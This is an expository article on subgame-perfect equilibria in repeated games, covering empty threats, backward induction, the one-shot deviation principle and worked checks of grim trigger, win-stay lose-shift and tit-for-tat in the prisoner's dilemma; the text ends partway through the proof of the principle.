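# Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Repeated Games: Definition, the One-Shot Deviation Principle, and Strict versus Weak Equilibria

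## Repeated games and the definition of subgame-perfect equilibrium

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player of a game, from which no player gains by departing, whatever has happened in the game so far. The concept belongs to noncooperative game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, in situations where nothing outside the game enforces agreements. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced it in 1965. By 1994, when he shared the Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and John Harsanyi, economists were using it to study decisions made in sequence, such as those of firms considering whether to enter a market, bargainers trading offers, and cartel members who meet every month.

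### Stage games, histories and strategies

A repeated game starts from a stage game, the game that the players play in each round. A stage game has a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every combination of actions. All players choose at once. The best-known stage game is the prisoner's dilemma, here with player 1's payoff written first:

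| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

The four payoffs are customarily labeled T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 4 for mutual cooperation, P = 0 for mutual defection, and S = −1 for cooperating against a defector. Defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does (5 rather than 4, or 0 rather than −1). But if both players defect, each gets 0 instead of the 4 they would get if both cooperated.

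In the repeated game, the same two people play repeatedly, and after each round both see the actions taken. The record of all past actions is called the public history. It is empty before the first round. There are four possible histories after one round and 4ᵗ after t rounds.

A strategy specifies an action after every possible history. In a two-round prisoner's dilemma there are five histories, the empty one and the four possible outcomes of the first round, so each player has 2⁵ = 32 strategies. A third round raises this to 21 histories and more than two million strategies. Many of a strategy's entries cover histories that the strategy itself rules out. For example, a player who plans to defect in the first round must still specify what to do in the second round after cooperating in the first. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a chapter of *A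 Course in Game Theory*, observe that Nash equilibrium does not need such entries but subgame perfection does. They suggest interpreting these entries as the other players' beliefs about what this player would do after deviating from the plan. On that interpretation, players do not entirely choose their own strategies, because they do not choose other players' beliefs.

Players in a long game also need a way to add up payoffs that arrive at different times, and the usual one is discounting. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A player who earns u₀ in the first round, u₁ in the second and so on has the total

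u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

so that the first round has weight 1. Two players who cooperate for ever get 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ) each, which comes to 8 when δ = 0.5 and to 40 when δ = 0.9. Many authors multiply the total by 1 − δ, which puts it back on the scale of the stage game and changes no comparison between strategies. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, also read δ as the probability that there will be another round. At δ = 0.9 the game then lasts ten rounds on average, and no player ever knows that the current round is the last.

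A player's continuation value at a given history is the discounted sum of payoffs the player expects from that history onward, with weight 1 on the round about to begin. It excludes payoffs from earlier rounds.

### Nash equilibrium and the empty threat

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile (one strategy for each player) in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The usual argument for the concept, as presented in *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002), is that players will follow a recommendation known to all of them only if none of them would rather do something else when they expect the others to follow it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

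The weakness of the concept shows as soon as one player moves after another. Consider a market with one firm in it, the incumbent, and a second firm that might enter. The entrant decides first. If it stays out it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, for 1 each, or fight a price war, for −1 each. With the entrant's payoff first:

| | Incumbent would accommodate | Incumbent would fight |
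|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. Each firm gets 1, whereas the entrant would get 0 by staying out and the incumbent would get −1 by fighting. In another, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight if it entered. Entering would give the entrant −1 instead of 0. The incumbent can't gain by changing its strategy either, because it gets 2 whenever the entrant stays out.

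But if the entrant comes in anyway, the incumbent must choose between payoffs of 1 and −1, and it will take the 1. The entrant can work this out beforehand, so the threat shouldn't deter it. The threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium only because it doesn't affect the incumbent's payoff when the entrant stays out. *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* (Gul 1997) gives a similar example. A boy threatens to complain to his parents unless his older brother returns a toy, although both boys would lose all their toys if he complained, and the older brother sensibly keeps the toy.

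Threats like this can work if the player who makes them can commit to them. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, advises modelling that ability as an earlier move in the game rather than accepting equilibria that rest on empty threats. Suppose the incumbent can sign a contract, before the entrant decides, that costs it 3 if it accommodates. This creates a different game, in which the incumbent gets −2 from accommodating and −1 from fighting, so it would fight, and an entrant who has seen the contract stays out.

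### Subgames and subgame perfection

Selten's remedy was to apply Nash's test to every part of a game that players could play as a game of its own. This is simplest in a game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and each knows all the earlier moves. Every decision point in such a game starts a subgame, which consists of the moves still possible from that point and the payoffs they lead to. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the incumbent's one-move game after entry.

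A subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that are never reached when everyone follows the profile. "Enter, accommodate" is an SPE. "Stay out, fight" is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game but not of the subgame after entry, where the incumbent gives up a payoff of 2 by fighting.

In a repeated game the players of each round move simultaneously, and nobody knows the other's current action when choosing. No subgame can therefore start halfway through a round. One starts at the beginning of each round, for every public history that could have led there. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, writes the condition for all games in which everyone sees and remembers all actions. In terms of continuation values, a profile σ is an SPE if for every public history h, every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ

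Vᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | h) ≥ Vᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | h).

Here Vᵢ( · | h) is player i's continuation value after history h, and σ₋ᵢ denotes the other players' strategies. Nash equilibrium requires the same inequality only at the empty history. When the game repeats infinitely and δ is constant, the subgame after any history is identical to the original game, because the same stage game repeats forever with the same discount weights. Only the players' continuation strategies can differ from one history to the next.

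Whether a Nash equilibrium is also an SPE can depend on the additional histories. Burkov and Chaib-draa show this with an altered prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, a lone defector gets 3 and the victim −1, but mutual defection gives 0 to player 1 and −2 to player 2. Suppose both players use grim trigger, cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. This is a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3, because player 1 could gain 1 by defecting but would then get 0 instead of 2 in every later round, and player 2 has even more to lose. Once player 1 has defected, however, grim trigger has player 2 defect from then on for −2 a round, when cooperating would give −1. Player 2 would not carry out the punishment, so the profile is not an SPE at any δ. With the payoffs 5, 4, 0 and −1 the punishment is credible, since defecting against a player who will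 defect forever gives 0 and cooperating gives −1.

### Why the history must be public

This definition depends on all players knowing the same history. To choose a best reply to the others' future play, a player has to know how they will play, which depends on the history. Rasmusen's definition of a subgame therefore requires a starting point that every player can tell apart from all other points in the game.

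Suppose that each player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma saw only their own actions and a noisy private signal of the other's. After a round in which both cooperated, player 1 might believe that player 2 defected, while player 2 correctly believes, without being certain, that both cooperated. Their strategies would have no common history to depend on, and no later round would start a subgame. The only subgame would be the whole game, so subgame perfection would add nothing to Nash equilibrium. Games with imperfectly observed actions therefore need other tools.

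The same problem arises in the entry game if the incumbent must choose between fighting and accommodating before it learns whether the other firm has entered. The payoff table is unchanged, but the incumbent's decision no longer starts a subgame, so "stay out, fight" becomes subgame-perfect by default, even though it relies on an empty threat.

Selten found this gap in his own definition. His 1965 paper, *Spieltheoretische Behandlung eines Oligopolmodells mit Nachfrageträgheit*, studied a market with few sellers and inertia in demand, and it introduced the requirement of equilibrium in every subgame under the name "perfect". According to Gul, theorists had until then assumed that a table of strategies and payoffs captures all that matters about a game played over time. Economists who wrote about entry had likewise assumed that an incumbent's low prices keep competitors away, without asking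 why a competitor should expect prices to stay low after it entered.

Ten years later Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, conceded that the requirement left difficulties in the unreached parts of some games. He called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect", and gave the old name to a stricter concept, now known as trembling-hand perfection. It keeps only those equilibria that are limits of equilibria in which players make mistakes with very small probabilities. Suppose the entrant in the hidden-entry game comes in by mistake with probability ε. The incumbent then expects 2(1 − ε) − ε from fighting and 2(1 − ε) + ε from accommodating. Accommodating is better however small ε is, which rules out the equilibrium that rests on the empty threat to fight. Selten also proved that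 every finite game in which players forget nothing they once knew or did has an equilibrium of the stricter kind, and that each of these is subgame-perfect.

### Backward induction

Backward induction is a mechanical way to find subgame-perfect equilibria in games that are certain to end. One picks the best action at each of the last decisions, replaces each decision with the resulting payoffs, and repeats the process one step earlier. In the entry game, the incumbent decides last and accommodates because it prefers 1 to −1. The entrant then gets 1 from entering and 0 from staying out, so it enters. Osborne and Rubinstein use backward induction to prove Kuhn's theorem, that every finite game of perfect information has an SPE. If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, the game has only one SPE.

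The procedure also solves the prisoner's dilemma when the number of rounds is fixed and known. With ten rounds, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible histories before the last round. After each one, the players face a single prisoner's dilemma with no future, so both defect. The continuation value from the tenth round is therefore 0 whatever they do in the ninth. Defecting in the ninth round gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so constant defection is the only SPE for any finite number of rounds and any δ.

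In this game, Nash equilibrium leads to the same actions as subgame-perfect equilibrium but allows more strategies. In a two-round version, suppose both players defect in the first round, and defect in the second unless both cooperated in the first, in which case they cooperate. This profile is a Nash equilibrium because a player who changes strategy alone cannot bring about joint cooperation in the first round, so the players never reach the case where they would cooperate in the second. It is not subgame-perfect because, after joint cooperation in the first round, each player could get 5 instead of 4 by defecting in the second.

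In other games even the actions differ. Dall'Ara, in *Repeated Games with Observable Actions*, constructs a two-round game without discounting, for which these numbers will serve:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | −2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player 1 plays D | −3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 always does better with D, and player 1's best reply to D is also D, so the stage game has a single equilibrium, in which both play D. The two-round game also has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 plays C in the first round and loses 1. Player 2 induces this by threatening to play C in the second round if player 1 plays D in the first. Player 1 could get 0 in the first round by playing D, but would then get at most −2 in the second, so player 1 accepts a total of −1. Player 2 would never carry out the threat, because C gives player 2 a lower payoff than D whatever player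 1 does. Backward induction therefore rules out this equilibrium.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium does not describe people's behavior very well when a finitely repeated game is long. In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, Selten (1994) acknowledges that experienced subjects in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas cooperate until shortly before the end. In signed passages of the same book, Osborne and Rubinstein disagree about how to interpret this. Rubinstein thinks that subjects who face twenty rounds ignore the final one until it is close, so an infinitely repeated game is the better model of their reasoning. Osborne answers that the infinite game has such a wide range of equilibria that agreement with one of them is uninteresting, and he attributes the failure of the finite model's prediction to backward induction. Osborne seems to have the stronger argument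 about prediction, but Rubinstein's point about which game the subjects think they are playing still stands.

The same difficulty arises when the entry game has many rounds. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, considered an incumbent with branches in a number of towns, each with one potential entrant, who decide in turn. With twenty towns and the payoffs from the entry game, the incumbent will accommodate in the last town, therefore also in the nineteenth, and so on back to the first, for a total of 20. If it had fought the first entrant and this had deterred the other nineteen, it would have earned −1 + 38 = 37. Most people would expect it to try. Yet in the SPE, an entrant who has watched ten price wars in a row still expects accommodation in the eleventh town. Subgame perfection assumes that players go on expecting equilibrium behaviour from somebody who has repeatedly departed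 from it, which is easy to accept after one slip but not after ten.

### An equilibrium that always exists

If the game has no known last round, backward induction has no starting point. But if the stage game has an equilibrium, playing that equilibrium after every history is still an SPE. No player's action then affects what the others do later, so a player's choice today matters only through today's payoff. The stage-game equilibrium already maximizes that payoff given the others' actions. This argument applies after every history, as subgame perfection requires.

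In the prisoner's dilemma this is constant defection. Its continuation value is 0 at every history, and a player who cooperates in any round gets −1 in that round and gains nothing later. Nash's theorem extends the result to all finite stage games, so every repetition of a finite game has an SPE, though the players may need to randomise. In matching pennies, where one player wants two coins to show the same side and the other wants them to differ, no pair of non-random actions is an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein note that Kuhn's theorem, which does not need randomisation, fails once players move simultaneously.

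This argument shows little more than that an SPE exists. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is an SPE at every δ. Grim trigger is also an SPE if δ is high enough, and it gives each player 4/(1 − δ) instead of 0. Verifying such a profile directly would require comparing it with infinitely many alternative strategies after infinitely many histories. In practice, theorists test changes to a single action instead.

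The definition requires a player's equilibrium payoff to be "at least as large" as the payoff from deviating, not "larger", so an equilibrium can have deviations that leave the payoff unchanged but none that raise it. Subgame perfection eliminates some of these ties, such as the incumbent's indifference about fighting an entrant who never enters, but not others. Osborne and Rubinstein give an example in which player 1 proposes how to split two identical objects, and player 2 either accepts or rejects, in which case both get nothing. If player 1 proposes to keep both, player 2 gets nothing either way. In one SPE player 2 accepts this proposal, so player 1 takes both objects. In another player 2 would reject it, so player 1 offers one each. The outcomes differ only because player 2 responds differently to a proposal that leaves them with nothing either way. An equilibrium that depends on a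 tie is weak, and one in which every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff is strict. The definition of an SPE does not distinguish between them.

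## How to check a strategy profile one action at a time

The one-shot deviation principle is a theorem that lets us check a profile by testing single actions. In a one-shot deviation, a player changes their action at one history and then returns to the original strategy. Under conditions that the discounted prisoner's dilemma meets, a profile is an SPE exactly when no player can gain from a one-shot deviation at any history.

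Dall'Ara states the theorem separately for games with and without a last round. Games without one must also satisfy continuity at infinity, which means that play in the distant future has a vanishing effect on the total payoff. Discounting guarantees this whenever the stage-game payoffs are bounded. With payoffs between −1 and 5 and δ = 0.8, everything after the fiftieth round can change a player's total by less than 0.001. The proof trims any profitable change of strategy until a single profitable change of action is left.

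In symbols, player i has no profitable one-shot deviation at history h if, for every action a,

uᵢ(σ(h)) + δVᵢ(σ | h′) ≥ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ(h)) + δVᵢ(σ | h″).

Here uᵢ is the payoff from the current round, h′ is h followed by the actions that σ prescribes, and h″ is h followed by the same actions except that player i plays a. The two sides differ in what player i does in the current round. From the next round on, everyone, including player i, follows σ on both sides, though σ may prescribe different actions after h″ than after h′.

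### Strategies as machines

There are still infinitely many histories to test. Most strategies that people study treat large groups of histories alike, however, and it is enough to test each group once. The standard way to find the groups is to write a strategy as a small machine. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines one by four things: a finite set of states, an initial state, a rule that names an action in each state, and a rule that names the next state, given the current state and what the other player has just done. A player who always cooperates needs one state. Tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last action, needs two. (The paper's own solution concept, semi-perfect equilibrium, is also shortened to "SPE" but is a different idea, which takes account of the cost of keeping extra states.)

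For an equilibrium check it is safer to write one machine for the whole profile, with transitions that depend on both players' actions, because a deviation changes the deviator's own record as well as what the other player saw. Every history then puts this joint machine in exactly one state, and the continuation values depend only on that state. The check has four steps:

1. Write the profile as a joint machine. Include every state that some sequence of actions can lead to, even if nobody reaches it while following the strategies.
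2. Find each player's continuation value in each state. It equals this round's payoff plus δ times the value in the next state, so there is one linear equation per state and player.
3. In each state, and for each player, replace the prescribed action with every other action in turn. Work out which state comes next, and compare this round's payoff plus δ times the value of that state with the value from step 2.
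4. If no replacement does better in any state, the profile is an SPE. If one does better in even one state, it is not.

The number of comparisons is the number of states times the number of players times the number of alternative actions each player has. A game with two players, two actions each, and four states requires eight comparisons, and symmetry often halves that number. A computer can therefore run the check on much larger games. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a study of firms that set prices with learning algorithms, includes a procedure that checks whether a profile is an SPE when strategies depend on the previous period's actions.

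The strategies below also look back only one round. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, list all sixteen rules of this kind that involve no randomness, one for each way of assigning an action to the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In their game a player can pay a cost of 1 to give the other a benefit b, which can be any number above 1. Setting b = 5 produces the running payoffs 5, 4, 0 and −1. These four rules are the best known, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

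| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only this player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |

Each of these strategies except always defect cooperates in the first round. The table uses a one-round version of grim trigger. In the full version, players never forget a defection. The two versions differ only if both players cooperate by mistake in the same round of the punishment. That takes two simultaneous deviations, so the difference doesn't affect the test.

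### Always defect and grim trigger

When both players always defect, the joint machine has one state, with value P/(1 − δ) for each player. A player who cooperates once gets S instead of P in that round, and the state stays the same. Since S is below P, always defect passes the one-shot deviation check at any δ.

Grim trigger has two states. In the cooperative state both players cooperate, and they stay there as long as neither defects. Any defection moves them both to the punishment state, where both defect for ever. The values are R/(1 − δ) in the cooperative state and P/(1 − δ) in the punishment state. In the cooperative state, a player who defects once gets T now and the punishment value from the next round. Grim trigger therefore passes in this state if

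R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the running example, the threshold for δ is 1/5. At δ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 8 and defecting is worth 5. At δ = 0.1, cooperating is worth 4.44 and defecting is still worth 5, so defecting is better.

In the punishment state, a player who cooperates once gets S instead of P and changes nothing later, so the test is again whether S is below P. Grim trigger failed in this state in the altered prisoner's dilemma of Burkov and Chaib-draa. The threshold from the cooperative state was correct in that game, but the punishment state also had to be checked.

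MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*, a chapter of lecture notes, arranges the comparison as a table, which helps when a stage game has many actions. To every cell of the stage game one adds δ times the continuation value that follows from that cell. The result is called the augmented stage game, and the strategies pass at that history if the prescribed actions are a Nash equilibrium of it. For grim trigger in the cooperative state, at δ = 0.5:

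| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 8, 8 | −1, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Mutual cooperation now yields the current 4 plus half of the future 8. Every other cell is the same as in the stage game, because it leads to a future worth 0. The augmented game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria of it. The test applies only to the actions that the strategies prescribe, so one never has to fill in the cells where two players deviate at once. The chapter uses the payoffs 6, 5, 1 and 0, which are the running payoffs plus 1. Its threshold is also 1/5, because adding a constant to every payoff changes no comparison.

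Experimenters usually cite the formula for grim trigger to show that cooperation is possible in their game. For example, *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studies people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with AI systems, using a discount factor of 0.8 and payoffs that put the threshold at 7/20, or 0.35. Mutual defection is an equilibrium there too, as the paper points out, and which equilibrium the players end up in depends on what each expects the other to do. A discount factor above the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that cooperation will last.

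Delaying a punishment raises the discount factor needed to deter defection. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) analyses a delayed grim trigger, in which a player cooperates only if both players cooperated two rounds earlier. Its threshold is the square root of the ordinary one, or about 0.447 with the running payoffs, because the odd and even rounds become separate games. A defection in round 7 leads to defection in rounds 9, 11, 13 and so on, but doesn't affect the even rounds. Each game is an ordinary grim trigger in which the next round is two rounds away. That round therefore has weight δ², which must be at least 1/5.

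### Win-stay, lose-shift

*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) describes win-stay, lose-shift as a reaction to one's own payoff. A player who received T or R in the last round repeats their action, and a player who received P or S switches. After mutual cooperation, both players receive R and keep cooperating. After a lone defection, the defector receives T and defects again, while the victim receives S and switches to defection. Both then receive P and switch back to cooperation, so a single mistake leads to exactly one round of mutual defection.

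The joint machine again has two states. Both players cooperate in the cooperative state, which follows rounds in which they chose the same action, and both defect in the punishment state, which follows rounds in which their actions differed. The cooperative value is R/(1 − δ), and the punishment value is P + δR/(1 − δ), since cooperation resumes after one round.

A player who defects in the cooperative state gains T − R at once and loses R − P in the next round. From then on, the player's payoffs are the same as without the defection. The strategy passes in this state if

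T − R ≤ δ(R − P), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With the running payoffs, the threshold for δ is 1/4, slightly above grim trigger's 1/5 because the punishment is much shorter. At δ = 0.8, cooperating yields 20 and defecting once yields 5 + 0.8 × 16 = 17.8.

In the punishment state, a player who cooperates straight away loses P − S in the current round. The players' actions also differ again, which delays the return to cooperation. At δ = 0.8, this deviation gives −1 + 0.8 × 16 = 11.8, compared with 16 for following the strategy. Both effects lower the player's total payoff whenever R is above P, so this state passes the check at every δ.

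Imhof and colleagues note that win-stay, lose-shift is also called "perfect tit-for-tat" because it is subgame-perfect for typical payoffs and tit-for-tat is not. How typical those payoffs are is open to question. One round of punishment can deter a defection only if the player loses more from the punishment than they gain from defecting, so T − R must be less than R − P, however patient the players are. Murase and colleagues find the same limit without discounting, where win-stay, lose-shift is a Nash equilibrium if the benefit of cooperation is at least twice its cost. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Robert Axelrod used in the computer tournaments that made tit-for-tat famous, both differences are 2. The threshold for δ is then exactly 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is not subgame-perfect for any δ below 1.

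Longer punishments avoid this problem. One of Rubinstein's machines punishes a defection for three rounds, then returns to cooperation. Suppose a defection by either player sends both into the punishment together. Defecting is the best reply to a defector, and neither player can change the punishment's length, so the punishment states pass the check. The cooperative state passes if T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + δ³). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this holds from δ of about 0.544, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. With the running payoffs it holds from about 0.201, so three rounds of punishment deter defection almost as well there as endless punishment.

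### Tit-for-tat

Two players using tit-for-tat can be in four situations, one for each outcome of the previous round, and here the players do not always do the same thing. After player 2 alone has defected, player 1 is supposed to defect and player 2 to cooperate. If both do so, their roles are reversed in the following round, and they take turns defecting for ever. For player 1 the equations are:

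- after both cooperated: V = R + δV, so V = R/(1 − δ)
- after only player 2 defected: V = T + δ(S + δV), so V = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²)
- after only player 1 defected: V = S + δ(T + δV), so V = (S + δT)/(1 − δ²)
- after both defected: V = P + δV, so V = P/(1 − δ)

A one-shot deviation always leads into one of the other situations. A player who defects when both should cooperate gets T, then S, then T, which is the same stream as in the second line. A player who cooperates when the strategy calls for punishing a lone defection gets R and restores mutual cooperation. At δ = 0.8 the comparisons come out like this:

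| Last round | Tit-for-tat prescribes | Value of following it | Value of deviating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | C | 20 | 11.7 |
| Only the other defected | D | 11.7 | 20 |
| Only this player defected | C | 8.3 | 0 |
| Both defected | D | 0 | 8.3 |

The strategy fails in two of the four cases because a patient player would rather not carry out the punishment. After a lone defection, punishing gives the victim 5, −1, 5, −1 and so on, worth about 11.7 in total, whereas ignoring the defection gives 4 in every period, worth 20. After mutual defection, a player who cooperates once gets −1 and then the same alternating payoffs, starting with 5, which is better than 0 in every period.

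Tit-for-tat is nonetheless a Nash equilibrium at δ = 0.8. It looks back only one round, so a best reply to it need not look back further, which leaves few candidates to check. Cooperating throughout gives 20, defecting throughout gives 5, and alternating between defection and cooperation gives 11.7. Neither player gains by deviating at the start, so the profitable one-shot deviations arise only after histories that the players never reach. Tit-for-tat illustrates Dall'Ara's point that the absence of profitable one-shot deviations is necessary for an SPE but not for a Nash equilibrium.

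With general payoffs, the four comparisons give four conditions on δ:

- after both cooperated: δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)
- after only the other defected: δ ≤ (T − R)/(R − S)
- after only this player defected: δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P)
- after both defected: δ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P)

The first two conditions both hold only if δ = (T − R)/(R − S), and the last two only if δ = (P − S)/(T − P). Tit-for-tat is therefore an SPE only when these two values are equal and δ equals them. With the running payoffs, both values are 1/5, so tit-for-tat is an SPE at δ = 0.2 and at no other δ. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they are 2/3 and 1/4, so it is not an SPE for any δ.

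Even at δ = 0.2, tit-for-tat passes the one-shot deviation test only because the two actions always tie. A player's continuation value is 5 when the other is about to cooperate and 0 when the other is about to defect. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 4 + 0.2 × 5 and defecting gives 5 + 0.2 × 0, and both equal 5. Against a defector, cooperating gives −1 + 0.2 × 5 and defecting gives 0, and both equal 0. Any sequence of actions is therefore a best reply. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the conditions on the payoffs and called the equilibrium "accidental" because it relies on a coincidence between payoffs and discount factors.

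They call a strategy reactive if it depends only on the other player's past actions. They also found that if even one player in an SPE uses a reactive strategy, the profile can remain an SPE over a range of the other player's discount factors only if both players defect after every history.

If two histories differ only in player 2's actions, a reactive strategy for player 2 continues identically after both. Player 1 therefore faces the same opponent after both and, because player 1 must play a best reply each time, must earn the same total discounted payoff. This is the tie in tit-for-tat. At a single δ, two different payoff streams can have the same total. But if the totals are equal for every δ in a range, the streams must be equal in every round. The four outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma give player 1 four different payoffs, so the actions must be the same too. Player 2's past actions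 then have no effect on later play, so player 2 never has a reason to cooperate, and neither does player 1.

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift escape this result because their players also react to their own defections. These are the thresholds for all four strategies:

| Strategy | General condition | Payoffs 5, 4, 0, −1 | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | none | every δ | every δ |
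| Grim trigger | δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) | from 1/5 | from 1/2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) | from 1/4 | no δ below 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | δ = (T − R)/(R − S) = (P − S)/(T − P) | only 1/5 | no δ |

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) did the same kind of search over all non-random strategies that look back one round. It solved the equations an optimal strategy must satisfy in every state, assuming both players use the same strategy, and found that always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay-lose-shift can each form an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is not among them.

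### Where checks go wrong

A common mistake is to test only the histories that occur when everyone follows the strategies. For tit-for-tat at δ = 0.8, this means testing only the situation after mutual cooperation, where following the strategy is worth 20 and deviating is worth 11.7, and wrongly concluding that tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect. The same mistake is possible in the entry game, where the most important history to test is one that never occurs when both players follow the strategies. MIT OpenCourseWare repeats that game infinitely, with the payoffs used earlier. In its strategy profile, the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight any entry, until the incumbent has accommodated once. After that, the entrant always enters and the incumbent always accommodates.

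If everyone follows these strategies, the entrant never enters, but we must still check how the incumbent would respond to an entry. Fighting gives the incumbent −1 now and keeps the entrant out forever, which is worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Accommodating gives 1 now and in every later round, which is worth 1 + δ/(1 − δ). Fighting is at least as good if δ is 2/3 or more. At δ = 0.5, fighting gives 1 and accommodating gives 2, so the threat to fight is not credible, as in the one-round game. No other one-shot deviation is profitable. The entrant would lose 1 by entering against an incumbent who will fight, and once the incumbent has accommodated, the players repeat the equilibrium of the stage game. An incumbent can therefore have a credible reputation for fighting when there is no last town, whereas backward induction ruled this out with twenty towns.

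The check must also include the states that a player reaches through his or her own mistake, which are easy to leave out. In Rubinstein's version of grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. Like the usual version, it is a Nash equilibrium from δ = 1/5. But if player 1 defects once by mistake, player 2 will defect for ever. Player 1 has seen only cooperation, so under the strategy player 1 cooperates in the next round and gets −1. Defecting would give 0, and both players defect from then on in either case, so the profile fails the check at every δ. A check with only two states, "nobody has defected" and "somebody has", would miss this failure, because the joint machine has another state in which player 2 is punishing and player 1 is still cooperating. The strategy is reactive, so the result of Kalai and colleagues already implies that it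 cannot pass the check over any range of δ.

Other errors come from wrong assumptions about what the deviator does next. People often compare cooperating forever with defecting forever. This gives the right answer for grim trigger, because the strategy itself calls for permanent defection after the first one, but it can give the wrong answer for tit-for-tat. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and permanent defection 6.5, so deviating from tit-for-tat on the path of play looks unprofitable. But a player who defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat alternates between 5 and 0, which is worth about 7.8. Tit-for-tat is therefore not even a Nash equilibrium at this δ.

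The opposite mistake is to assume that the deviator goes back to cooperating when the strategy requires something else at the new history. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both players defect after a lone defection. With the running payoffs at δ = 0.2, a player who deviates once therefore gets 5, 0 and then 4 forever, a discounted total of 5.2. Cooperation is worth 5, so the deviation is profitable. If we instead assume that the deviator cooperates while the other player punishes, the payoffs are 5, −1, 0 and then 4 forever, a discounted total of 4.84, and the strategy wrongly appears to pass the check.

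## Why checking single deviations is enough

Two changes of action can raise a player's payoff together even when neither does alone. Suppose a box holds 3 and its key costs 1, and take the strategy "don't buy the key, and if you have it anyway, don't open the box". Buying the key and leaving the box shut loses 1, and planning to open the box without buying the key changes nothing, but doing both gains 2. A test that changed one action at a time and measured the result only from the start of the game would wrongly accept this strategy.

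The one-shot deviation test detects the mistake because it covers every history and measures payoffs from that history onward. A player who already holds the key gets 3 by opening the box and 0 by leaving it shut, so the strategy fails the test there. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the general argument for a pair of changes. If the two together raise the player's payoff and the earlier one alone doesn't, then the later one alone must raise it from the point where the player makes it. The proof for finite games extends this to any number of changes.

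### Undoing the last departure

Suppose a profile σ passes the test. Suppose also, contrary to the theorem, that after some history h player i has another strategy τ that earns strictly more than σᵢ while the others keep to σ. In a finite game τ can depart from σᵢ at only finitely many histories. We can remove these departures one at a time:

1. Among the histories where τ departs from σᵢ, pick a longest one and call it h\*. After h\*, τ and σᵢ prescribe the same actions.
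2. From h\* onward, τ is therefore just a one-shot deviation. Since σ passes the test, following σᵢ at h\* gives player i at least as much from there on.
3. Replace τ's action at h\* with σᵢ's and leave the rest of τ alone. If play never reaches h\*, player i's payoff stays the same. If play reaches h\* after k rounds, the payoff from h changes by δᵏ times the difference in step 2, which is not negative.
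4. The new strategy earns at least as much as τ and has one departure fewer. Repeat until no departures remain.

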